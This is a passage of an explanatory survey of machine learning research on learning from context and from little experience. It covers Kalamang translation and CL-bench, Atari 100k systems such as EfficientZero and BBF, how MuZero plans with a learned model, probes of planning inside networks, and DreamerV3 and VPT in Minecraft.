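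Tanzer and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters they share with a reference translation. The best model of 2023 reached 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials reached 51.6 and 57.0. The next year, Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model, with the whole book in its input, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who learned from the same book. The identification account can't be complete, because even if a model learned what translation is during pretraining, it had to get the Kalamang words from the prompt.

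Learning a language from a grammar book suggests learning its rules as well as its words, however. A grammar book explains the rules in prose and illustrates them with translated sentences. One explanation, for instance, covers how *lenget*, "villager", is formed from *leng*, "village", and how its ending changes when it is the last word of a sentence's object. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tests the explanations and the translated sentences separately. Almost all the improvement in translation came from the sentences. A small conventional translation model fine-tuned on them did about as well as a language model given the book.

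This would disappoint a linguist, since the main purpose of a grammar book is to explain the grammar. The models learned from the Kalamang examples much as GPT-3 had learned from the examples in its prompt, though the prompt was longer and the words were unfamiliar. The result covers the models and translation tests of 2024, so it doesn't show that later models can't apply a written grammar rule. Researchers still use the test, and *SIEVE* (2026) applies it to the problem of getting the contents of such a book into a model's weights.

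Putting material into the weights isn't obviously better. Lampinen and colleagues, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), built data sets of invented facts to keep out anything a model might know, and gave models the same facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Facts in the prompt were generally the more flexible. For example, a fine-tuned model that has learned that A is larger than B may fail to conclude that B is smaller than A, while a model with that sentence in its input has little trouble. Fine-tuning worked better when Lampinen and colleagues first had a model draw such conclusions in context and then added them to the training data. (Whether a model keeps anything it learned in a prompt is a separate matter, because its weights are unchanged when the conversation ends.)

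Adrian de Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) argues that in-context learning counts as learning under a mathematical definition, then tests it while varying the examples, the wording and how closely the test cases resemble the examples. Accuracy rose with more examples, but it varied widely between formally similar tasks and fell when the test cases differed from the examples, which wouldn't be expected of someone who had grasped the underlying rule.

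### CL-bench: new rules, manuals and data

Most of these tests use short examples or a single language. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure learning from the kind of material people meet at work. Experts wrote 500 documents or collections of documents containing new knowledge, such as the laws of a fictional country, the syntax of a new programming language or the results of an experiment. They then wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on this material. Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no checks each, and a model solves a task only if it passes them all. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and two other models agreed with its grades more than 90% of the time.

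Tencent and Fudan University followed their CL-bench in April 2026 with *CL-bench Life*, which is made up of material such as group chats, personal notes and bank statements.

| Model | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 16.9% |
| One model without the documents | under 1% | 1.7% |

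The last row matters most for the dispute about identification. Models solve almost none of these tasks from prior knowledge alone, so their successes depend on material in the prompt. There appear to be no published scores on either test for the frontier models released since the spring of 2026, so the table may not show the current limit.

The low scores are hard to interpret, partly because a task counts as solved only if the model passes every check. If checks were independent, a model would need to pass about 96% of them to solve half the tasks. On CL-bench Life, GPT-5.4 solves 19% of tasks under this rule, but about 77% if passing 60% of a task's checks is enough. Both tests also compare models only with one another, so they can't show how far models fall short of human learning.

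Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed failures on CL-bench in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. In their runs, GPT-5.1 solved 22.55% of the tasks but passed 76% of the individual checks. It failed 281 tasks by a single check, and in three-quarters of those cases the check concerned a local rule about form or procedure, such as an exact label the document prescribes. In a similar example from Dou and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had to write a delivery plan from the manual for a fictional drone system. It correctly refused to use a command that isn't in the manual, but it left out the compulsory airspace request and the drone's number.

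When Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to list the rules a task imposed, its lists covered 94% of the relevant checks. They then had it write such a list before answering, check its draft against the list and repair the draft. This raised the share of solved tasks by less than six percentage points, to 28.14%, while a general round of criticism with the same amount of computing gave no improvement. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from not applying rules that the model can find in the text when asked. That is a real weakness in an assistant, but it differs from being unable to learn the rules, and the limited gain means it doesn't explain every failure.

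Models did worst in the CL-bench category where the document doesn't state the rules and they have to infer laws from experimental data or work inside a simulated environment. The ten models averaged 11.8%, and GPT-5.1 scored 18.1%, compared with its score of more than 40% on tasks that require applying written regulations. Tasks in the weaker category still give the model all its data in advance, whereas a player of an unfamiliar game has to discover the rules by choosing which actions to try.

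## Atari: learning a video game from two hours of play

Researchers have long used video games to study that kind of discovery, especially games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. A program receives the image on the screen, moves the joystick or presses the button, and then receives any change in its score. It has to learn everything else about the game by playing.

The best-known early success was DQN, the deep Q-network that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues presented in 2015. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table of values, because an Atari game has far too many possible screens to list. The network takes in the screen and outputs an estimated value for each action. As in the maze, training moves each estimate towards this target:

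r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Suppose the network gives firing a value of 4.0, the shot earns 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has a value of 5.0. With γ at 0.99, the target is 5.95, so training raises the value of firing. The value of firing also rises on similar screens, because the same weights compute all the values.

Lake and colleagues report that DQN matched or beat a professional games tester on 29 of 49 games. But DQN played each game for 200 million frames, or about 925 hours according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), while the tester had practised each game for about two hours. Besides doing so badly at Frostbite, DQN had trouble with other games that require long-term planning.

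### The Atari 100k test

In the Atari 100k test, a program gets about two hours to play each game, as the tester did. Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced the test, which covers 26 games and allows 100,000 decisions in each. The game repeats each action for four frames, so 100,000 decisions last 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes at 60 frames a second. In the usual version, the program starts each game with an untrained network.

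Researchers report the results as human-normalised scores. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play earns 1.7 points and the tester earned 30.5. Ye and colleagues' system, EfficientZero, earned 414.1:

100 × (414.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 1,432%

In Alien, the same system earned 808.5 points, compared with 227.8 for random play and 7,127.7 for the tester, which gives it a normalized score of 8%. Its mean over the two games is 720%, even though it plays Alien very badly.

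A few games with very high scores can dominate the mean. The median avoids this, but it depends only on the games in the middle, so it doesn't reflect how low the worst scores are. Many researchers now prefer the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all games and averages the middle half of the scores.

### SimPLe: practice on predicted frames

Kaiser and colleagues presented the test together with SimPLe, a system that works much like Dyna. Its model is a video predictor that takes an action into account when generating the next frames. A model-free algorithm then trains on the predicted video instead of the real game.

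SimPLe was the first system to do well after so little play, but it soon became unclear whether its model was the reason. Kielak, and separately van Hasselt and colleagues, argued that Rainbow, a model-free descendant of DQN, could do about as well if tuned for small amounts of data. In the scores that Ye and colleagues list, SimPLe has the higher mean, 44.3% to 26.4%, but the tuned Rainbow has the higher median, 20.4% to 14.4%. Two games, Crazy Climber and Krull, contribute about 19 of the 44 percentage points in SimPLe's mean.

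### EfficientZero: planning with better predictions

EfficientZero uses its model to choose actions. It builds on MuZero, which searches through possible sequences of actions in a model it has learned. MuZero had beaten human scores with far more data, but its median score after two hours of play was only 22.7%. Ye and colleagues made three changes to MuZero.

EfficientZero's most important change to MuZero gives the model more to learn from. MuZero's model turns the screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and predicts how an action changes those numbers rather than the image. MuZero trains this model only to predict rewards, values and the search's choice of actions, which isn't enough when there is little data. EfficientZero also encodes the real next screen and trains the model to bring its predicted hidden state closer to that encoding. Each step then supplies hundreds of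 numbers to learn from, even if no points were scored. This is called self-supervised learning because the training signal comes from the observations themselves.

EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over the next few steps, the quantity used in the search, instead of the reward at each step, because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In Pong, if the player's bat stays still while the ball approaches, it is easy to predict that the player will lose a point soon but hard to predict in which frame.

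The remaining change corrects the targets for the value estimates. MuZero calculates each target by adding the rewards from several recorded steps to an estimate of the rewards that follow. Older recordings show how a weaker version of the system played, so EfficientZero uses fewer steps from them and runs a new search to estimate the rest.

Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn:

| System | Mean | Median |
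|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without predicting the next hidden state | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| Without predicting total reward | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without corrected value targets | 147% | 84% |
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| DQN, with 500 times as much play | 220% | 95.9% |

EfficientZero was the first system to exceed the tester's level on both averages after two hours of play, and it beat the tester on 14 of the 26 games. Search was clearly not enough by itself, since MuZero used it too. To see how the added self-supervised training had changed the model, Ye and colleagues trained a separate network to turn hidden states back into images. States predicted up to five steps ahead gave recognisable screens only when the model had received the self-supervised training.

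### BBF: a similar score without planning

Two years later, *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) presented BBF, a model-free system that reached a similar level without looking ahead or practising in a simulation. BBF learns values in much the same way as DQN, but with a 15-layer network in place of DQN's small one. It updates that network on stored experience eight times per decision, 32 times as often as DQN, which updated once every four decisions.

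When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of SR-SPR, the system they had started from, without other changes, its performance collapsed. Networks that train heavily on a small amount of experience tend to overfit to their earliest data. BBF counters this by partly resetting its network every 40,000 updates. It moves the image-processing layers halfway towards random values, resets the final layers completely, and then retrains on the stored experience.

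After each reset, BBF also raises the discount γ in its targets from 0.97 to 0.997, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 5% of its value at first and 74% later. Over the same period, it reduces the number of recorded steps in each target from ten to three. Targets with more recorded steps speed up learning but lead to less accurate values, so BBF starts with ten for speed and ends with three for accuracy. A 2024 overview of the field, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient, followed by the extra updates and the resets.

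| | EfficientZero | BBF |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 194.3% | 224.7% |
| Median | 109.0% | 91.7% |
| Interquartile mean | 102.0% | 104.5% |
| Games above the tester's score | 14 | 12 |
| Computing per game | 8.5 hours on 4 GPUs and about 512 processor cores | 10 hours on half a GPU and 1 processor |

EfficientZero and BBF play about equally well. Which one scores higher depends on which average is used, and the EfficientZero figures rest on only three runs per game, compared with 50 for BBF. Planning with a model is therefore not necessary to reach this level on Atari 100k.

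Prediction still matters in BBF, which also trains its network to predict its own encoding of future screens. Schwarzer and colleagues call this method "extremely similar" to EfficientZero's, and BBF did substantially worse when they removed it. BBF uses what it learns from this training only to improve how it represents the screen. The two systems also reuse their experience to about the same extent, because EfficientZero makes fewer updates but uses eight times as much data in each one.

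Predictive training and heavy reuse of experience probably account for most of the improvement, and search for less of it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the systems differ in many other ways and the tests in the EfficientZero table removed Ye and colleagues' additions but not the search.

Atari 100k may also fail to measure a benefit of planning. In the T-maze, the model-based learner did better when the food moved. In Atari 100k, the reward stays the same throughout, so a system that could switch goals immediately would score no higher for it.

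### Frostbite, eight years on

In Frostbite, the game of Lake and colleagues' challenge, the scores after two hours of play don't favour the model-based systems:

| System | Frostbite points | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 65 | 0% |
| SimPLe | 255 | 4% |
| MuZero | 255 | 4% |
| EfficientZero | 296 | 5% |
| BBF | 2,385 | 54% |
| SR-SPR | 2,585 | 59% |
| Human tester | 4,335 | 100% |

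The three model-based systems made little progress toward the tester's score, while the two model-free ones got more than halfway there, possibly because a model can't predict parts of the game that the system has never reached. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) notes that purely random play doesn't reach the later stages of games such as Frostbite. But model-free systems also begin with random play, so this can't be the whole explanation.

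BBF and SR-SPR have made substantial progress towards the learning speed required by the Frostbite Challenge, but they were not tested here on its other requirement, coping with changed goals.

### One model for 26 games

EfficientZero and BBF train a new network for every game, so nothing they learn in one helps with the next. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single agent on all 26 games at once. Its world model combines a transformer that all games share with several specialised ones, which it selects among according to the game. Games that change the weights in similar ways early in training also share an image encoder. The policy then trains on sequences that the world model generates.

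This agent had a mean score of 110.4%. Zhang and colleagues compare it with 114.2% for STORM, a 2023 system that uses 26 separate models and has twice as many weights in total. The gap may be larger, because another 2026 comparison lists STORM at 126.6%. Either way, one shared model can play 26 quite different games with a modest loss in score. Since the agent trained on all of them from the start, the result doesn't show whether knowing 26 games would help it learn another one faster.

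Kim studied how large such a shared model should be. With a separate model for each game, increasing the size improved predictions in some games and made them worse in others. When one model learned all 26 games together, increasing its size beyond a certain point improved its performance on every game. Training on all the games apparently kept the large models from overfitting to a single game's small data set.

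Policies that learned entirely inside Kim's world models reached a median of 77%, but this figure isn't comparable with the others. Here 100% is the score of an expert program that had trained for hundreds of millions of steps. The same program also supplied the data, so Kim's systems learned from two hours of expert play per game, which is much easier than learning from two hours of their own attempts.

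### The best recent scores

Another model-free system has the highest interquartile mean in a 2026 comparison. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an interquartile mean of 107.0%, a median of 104.5% and a mean of 179.9%. BBF has a higher mean, and EfficientZero, which the comparison leaves out, has a higher median, so this isn't a clear record.

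Chen and colleagues found a feedback loop in DQN-style learning. If firing earns a point, training raises the value of firing on that screen and on the similar screen that follows. The "max" in the target is then likely to select firing on that next screen, which raises the original value again. If the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, this loop can push the value of an action that earned one point towards 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Their system breaks the loop by preventing the target from using the same action for the next step when that action has just earned a reward. The system also averages several networks and resets layers in which a few weights have grown much larger than the rest.

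General-purpose models haven't replaced these specialists. *AtariBench* (2026) tests vision-language models on 30 seconds of play per game. Game-specific reinforcement learning agents were available for 16 games and ranked first on 14 of them. So pretraining on text and images hadn't yet made the vision-language models good Atari players. The test doesn't measure how fast either kind of system learns, because the specialists had trained on their games beforehand.

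### What "human level" leaves out

BBF's average was above 100%, but it did very poorly in some games. It scored 14% in Alien, 3% in Seaquest and practically 0% in Private Eye, where it earned 40.5 points and the tester earned 69,571. Schwarzer and colleagues note that no system had reached the tester's level on all 26 games without playing for far more than two hours.

The 26 games are also easier than the rest. BBF did considerably worse on 29 other Atari games, but so did DQN, and BBF roughly matched DQN on both sets with one five-hundredth of the play. *Simple, Good, Fast* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2025) points out that the games are usually deterministic. The same actions from the same starting point always have the same result, so a system could in principle do well by memorising a sequence of moves. Schwarzer and colleagues checked for this by making the game repeat the previous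 action 25% of the time, whatever BBF chose, and BBF's scores hardly changed. Other systems rely on small adjustments by their designers. Robine and colleagues, for instance, followed earlier work in making their agent choose its actions much less randomly in Freeway than in the other games.

The human data are even more limited. Researchers still use the tester's scores from the DQN work, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) does for all 26 games. Scores from one tester don't show how much players vary, and Lake and colleagues add that the tester had probably played some of the games before. A comparison of learning speed also needs to measure how quickly a person improves, which a single score after two hours of practice can't show.

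*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured people much earlier in learning. A language model wrote browser versions of eight games, including Breakout and Seaquest. Twenty people played each one for 100 seconds, with instructions only about the controls. Two standard model-free algorithms then trained on the same games.

At least one of the two algorithms reached the average human score on six of the eight games, but often only after a great deal of play. Only one algorithm learned Flappy Bird, and it needed 1 million steps to match the human average. Only the other succeeded in CoinRun, after 81 million steps. Neither matched the human average in Caveflyer or VVVVVV.

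These algorithms weren't designed to learn from little data, and Truong and colleagues didn't tune them for each game, so BBF or EfficientZero would probably have needed much less play. The players may also have known similar games. Still, people had reached these scores within their first 100 seconds, and Atari 100k can't measure such an early difference, because its human score comes from someone who had already practised for two hours.

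## MuZero: planning with a model the system learned itself

MuZero played Atari badly after two hours of practice, but its designers at DeepMind had built it for much more practice than that. Programs that plan had beaten world champions at chess and Go, but only when given the rules or a perfect simulator. Model-free programs needed neither and had the best results on Atari, but they were far behind at chess and Go. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) set out in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* to build one program that could do well at both Atari and the board games.

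MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, used the rules of the game in three ways during its search: to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero learns a model that replaces all three. It still receives the legal moves in the real position and the result of each game, but it looks ahead using only its own predictions.

### Three learned functions

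The model consists of three neural networks that train together:

- representation: s⁰ = h(observations so far)
- dynamics: r, s′ = g(s, a)
- prediction: p, v = f(s)

MuZero uses three learned functions, h, g and f. The function h turns the real board or screen into a hidden state. Given a hidden state and an action, g predicts the reward and the next hidden state. Given a hidden state, f returns a policy p, which gives each action a probability, and a value v, the expected reward from there on. To look two moves ahead, MuZero applies h once, g twice, and f to each state it reaches.

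MuZero predicts hidden states instead of images for practical reasons. A single frame of its Atari input contains 27,648 numbers, most of which make no difference to the choice of action. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that a model trained to reproduce such frames uses most of its capacity on detail that may be irrelevant, and that planning with predicted images takes too much computing. MuZero's model only has to produce the same rewards and values as the real game for a given series of actions, a property called value equivalence. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board or keep information that has no bearing on reward.

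The dynamics function predicts a single outcome for each action, so it doesn't suit games with dice. The 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning* lists later versions that remove such limits: Stochastic MuZero handles games of chance such as backgammon, and Sampled MuZero handles very large or continuous ranges of actions.

### A search of five simulations

MuZero chooses its actions with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current situation and follows the tree until it reaches an action it hasn't tried from that point. It then uses g and f to predict the result, adds the new state to the tree, and updates the average value of every action along the path. MuZero takes the new state's value from f, whereas traditional versions estimate it by playing on at random.

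At each point in the tree, the simulation follows the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far, or 0 for an untried action. P(a) is the probability the policy assigns to the action, n(a) is how often the search has followed it, and N is the total for all actions at that point. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly. The second term is larger for actions with a high P(a), but it shrinks each time the search follows the action, so the search eventually tries actions it has neglected.

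For example, a puzzle might let the player push a box left or right. The value is the estimated chance of solving the puzzle, and there is no reward before the end. The policy gives pushing left a probability of 60% and pushing right 40%.

| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Push followed | New value | Average for that push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | 0.4 | 0.40 |
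| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | left | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | right | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.13 | right | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.13 | right | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The first simulation is a tie, which the example settles in favour of the policy's preference. The second goes one move further down the same branch and finds a very low value, perhaps because the box is now stuck in a corner. The average for left drops, and the search switches to right. (MuZero also rescales the averages to run from 0 to 1, a step the example leaves out.)

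After five simulations, the search has tried right three times and left twice. If MuZero picks its action in proportion to these counts, as it does early in its Atari training, it pushes right 60% of the time, whereas without the search it would have pushed left 60% of the time.

### Training on the results of the search

MuZero stores its games along with the results of its searches. In training, it takes a stored position, runs the model forward five steps using the actions it really took, and adds up the errors:

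total error = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), for steps k = 0 to 5

There is also a small penalty for large weights. The target for the reward is the reward that followed in the real game. The target for the policy is the share of simulations that followed each action, which is 40% left and 60% right in the example. In board games, the target for the value is the final result, counted as −1, 0 or +1. In Atari, it is

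z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν₁₀

where the u terms are the next ten rewards and ν₁₀ is the search's own estimate of the value after them. Training therefore moves the policy towards what the search found, and the next search starts from a better policy.

### Superhuman play after years of practice

In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, even though it used a smaller network for each simulated move. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In Atari, it beat the best earlier model-free system, R2D2, on 42 of 57 games. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze learns more from each game by repeating old searches with the latest network.

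| System | Frames of play per game | Median human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% |
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% |
| LASER (model-free) | 200 million | 431% |
| MuZero on Atari 100k (26 games) | 400,000 | 22.7% |

MuZero used 20 billion frames for each game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. In Frostbite, it scored 255 points after two hours of practice and 631,379 after the full amount. More practice didn't always help. MuZero still scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human score is 4,753.

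Schrittwieser and colleagues don't report how many games MuZero played against itself to learn the three board games. They used 1,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games for each one, and training used about two billion positions.

### How much of this came from searching

Schrittwieser and colleagues first varied how long trained systems searched. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger with up to 10 seconds per move, 100 times as long as in training, and its learned model did as well as AlphaZero's perfect one. In Atari, extra search helped only a little and stopped helping at about 100 simulations. MuZero also played Atari well using the policy alone, which suggests that the network had learned most of what the search could find.

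Search can also help while a system is learning. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested these uses separately on eight tasks, including two Atari games, Go on a small board, Sokoban and the control of simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of full MuZero. All versions trained for the same large number of steps.

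| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one step of look-ahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and also in final play | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, by giving the network better targets and leading it into more useful situations to learn from. Search in final play made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Even in Go and Sokoban, a search limited to two steps during training produced a reasonably strong policy. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular test tasks, possibly including Sokoban, don't require much sophisticated reasoning.

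Newer work on robot-style control also finds that the amount of search needed varies widely. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that, instead of building a tree, generate many candidate action sequences, score each with a world model, and generate new candidates near the best ones. The study looked for a smaller number of candidates that would keep the success rate close to its original level.

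On Push-T, a task of pushing an object into place, the system INTACT succeeded 96% of the time in development tests whether it scored 9,000 or 2,400 candidate sequences per decision. INTACT, which also learns to propose actions directly, needed only 3.3% of the original search on three of its four tasks, while LeWM, which relies on the search, needed between 13.3% and 80%. The systems differ in other ways, but this fits the pattern in MuZero, where a good policy reduces the amount of search needed.

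### Planning without a search procedure

If a network can learn from the results of a search, it might also learn to plan without a built-in search algorithm. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

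Guez and colleagues' network, DRC, has a memory laid out like the board, and its main version updates that memory three times before each move. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of levels it hadn't seen before, compared with 84% for a system built to simulate future steps. When the researchers made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, as one would expect if it used the time to plan.

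An explicit search could still solve more of the hardest levels. A version of DRC solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a smaller DRC solved 94% in 10 hours.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, which a large collection of learned rules of thumb might also produce. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined the internals of a DRC network. The paper defines planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result. This definition doesn't require a separate world model.

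They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the network's memory. For each square, one probe predicted which direction the player would next push a box off it, if ever. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had evidently computed much of this information itself. Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. The network extended these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some levels it replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one that worked.

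A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tried changing the plan in the network's memory. They found that they could steer the network into forming and carrying out a different plan. This result is much stronger evidence of planning than the network's behaviour alone. The network also began to benefit from extra computation time at about the same point in training as the plans appeared.

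Two other studies support this account. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) finds that many parts of DRC's memory directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a much smaller DRC also forms plans, but only short ones, and does considerably worse on levels that need long plans.

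There is similar evidence from chess. Leela Chess Zero, a leading program, combines a search with a network that suggests moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple probe of its activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the network's activity on the squares of those future moves had an unusually large effect on the move it chose.

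Jenner and colleagues chose positions in which look-ahead was likely, so their results don't show how often the network uses it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and of processing several alternative lines, but both depended heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that tendencies learned in training can override look-ahead, so a network that can look ahead may still play a move that doesn't reflect it.

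"Model-free" therefore describes how a network learned, and a model-free network may still predict the consequences of actions internally. The model-free system BBF did about as well as EfficientZero on Atari 100k, but that result compares training methods, so it can't show whether planning is useful. But the model-free networks that learned to plan did so only with a great deal of practice. The network that Bush and colleagues studied had trained for 250 million steps on Sokoban alone.

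### Planning in unfamiliar situations

A person who understands how a game works can consider a strategy they have never tried. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model allows this. The researchers trained MuZero on the Atari game Breakout and on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a series of actions with the actual rewards.

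The predictions were very accurate for the first few steps but got worse further ahead, even for actions MuZero would usually choose. They were also less accurate for actions it was less likely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training made large errors about the better policies the system learned later. This limits what a search can find, because it has no basis for choosing a better strategy if the model doesn't predict that the strategy is better.

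He and colleagues then replaced the policy in the search formula with equal probabilities for all actions, so that the search had to rely on the model. They also estimated values by continuing play with random actions inside the model. The search failed completely in Breakout and the landing task and did poorly at balancing the pole. The same search did far better with a perfect simulator. So besides saving time, the policy keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is reliable.

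The result comes from only three tasks and may not apply to models trained with additional signals, such as EfficientZero's. It is also compatible with MuZero's success in Go, because the policy guided the search there.

To test novelty more directly, Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and then gave it new ones. More search with the learned model improved the results very slightly, up to 125 simulations, and then made them worse. A perfect simulator helped more, but the scores still levelled off far below what MuZero could reach by training on the new mazes. An accurate model wasn't enough because the search also depended on a policy and value estimates that MuZero had learned on the training mazes. MuZero can plan at a superhuman level in a game it has practised for the equivalent of years, but these experiments give no sign that it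 can do so soon after starting a new one.

A change of goal would probably be harder still for MuZero. The model-based learner in the T-maze adapted at once when the food moved. But MuZero's hidden state only has to contain information that helps predict the original reward, so it may lack what a new goal requires. Its values and policy would also be wrong for the new goal. None of these studies changed a game's goal, so this is an inference from how MuZero learns.

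## Minecraft: reaching a diamond by practising inside a learned simulation

MuZero uses its model each time it chooses a move. The Dreamer systems, also from Google DeepMind, use theirs as Dyna did, to practise beforehand. Their best-known test is Minecraft, a game in which the player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world of blocks, gathers materials and makes tools. The task is to find a diamond, which takes twelve items in roughly this order:

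log → planks → stick → crafting table → wooden pickaxe → cobblestone → stone pickaxe → iron ore → furnace → iron ingot → iron pickaxe → diamond

According to the Dreamer papers, an experienced player takes about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or 24,000 actions at the game's rate of 20 a second. This may be a slight overestimate, because the figure comes from *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), which gives a median of over 20 minutes for a diamond pickaxe, the next item after the diamond.

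Trial and error is unlikely even to start this chain. Chopping one log with the ordinary controls requires holding down the attack button for 60 actions in a row. A program that presses the button at random half the time would manage this about once in 2⁶⁰ (roughly a billion billion) attempts.

### VPT: copying people first

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI got around this with imitation. The web has a great deal of Minecraft video, but it doesn't record which keys the player pressed. They therefore paid players to record about 2,000 hours of play along with their key presses and mouse movements. They trained a network on these recordings to identify each action from the frames before and after it, which is easier than predicting what a player will do next. The network got 90.6% of key presses right.

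Baker and colleagues used this network to label 70,000 hours of web video and trained a policy to copy the players. The policy made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. They then trained it further on videos of the early game. Finally, they used reinforcement learning in the game itself, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. This last stage took 14 billion frames, about 22 years of play.

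The finished system found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games, compared with 15% for people with the same goal. People were better at making the diamond pickaxe, succeeding in 12% of games compared with the system's 2.5%. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage earned almost no reward.

### DreamerV3: learning from imagined play

DreamerV3 had no human recordings to copy. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe a world model that compresses what the program receives into a compact state and predicts how that state changes. At each step t it computes:

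- a memory of the past: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- a code zₜ for the current screen, from the screen and hₜ
- a prediction ẑₜ of that code, from hₜ alone
- the reward, whether the game continues, and a reconstruction of the screen, all from hₜ and zₜ

Here a is the action. Training brings the prediction ẑₜ closer to the real code zₜ. Once the two are close, the model can run without screen images, using each prediction as the input for the next step.

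The policy trains entirely on simulated rollouts. Each one starts from a recorded moment of real play and continues for about 15 steps, with the policy choosing actions and the world model predicting the results. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come after the rollout ends. Training makes a rollout's actions more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. In the real game, the policy chooses actions without first simulating their results.

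Fifteen steps are less than a second of Minecraft, so the system depends on the critic to estimate nearly all future reward. DreamerV3's discount γ is 0.997, so a reward 50 seconds away counts for about 5% of its value and one 20 minutes away for practically nothing. A reward for the diamond alone therefore could not guide the first steps. Hafner and colleagues give the system one point the first time it obtains each of the twelve items in a game. They describe the result as achieved without human data, which is true, but these rewards direct the system towards useful items along the way.

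DreamerV3's hidden state has to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen, unlike MuZero's. On a set of 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the state, and found that reconstruction mattered much more.

They also wanted one group of settings to work everywhere, which is difficult because rewards can be fractions in one task and thousands in another. DreamerV3 therefore predicts many quantities on a compressed scale:

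symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

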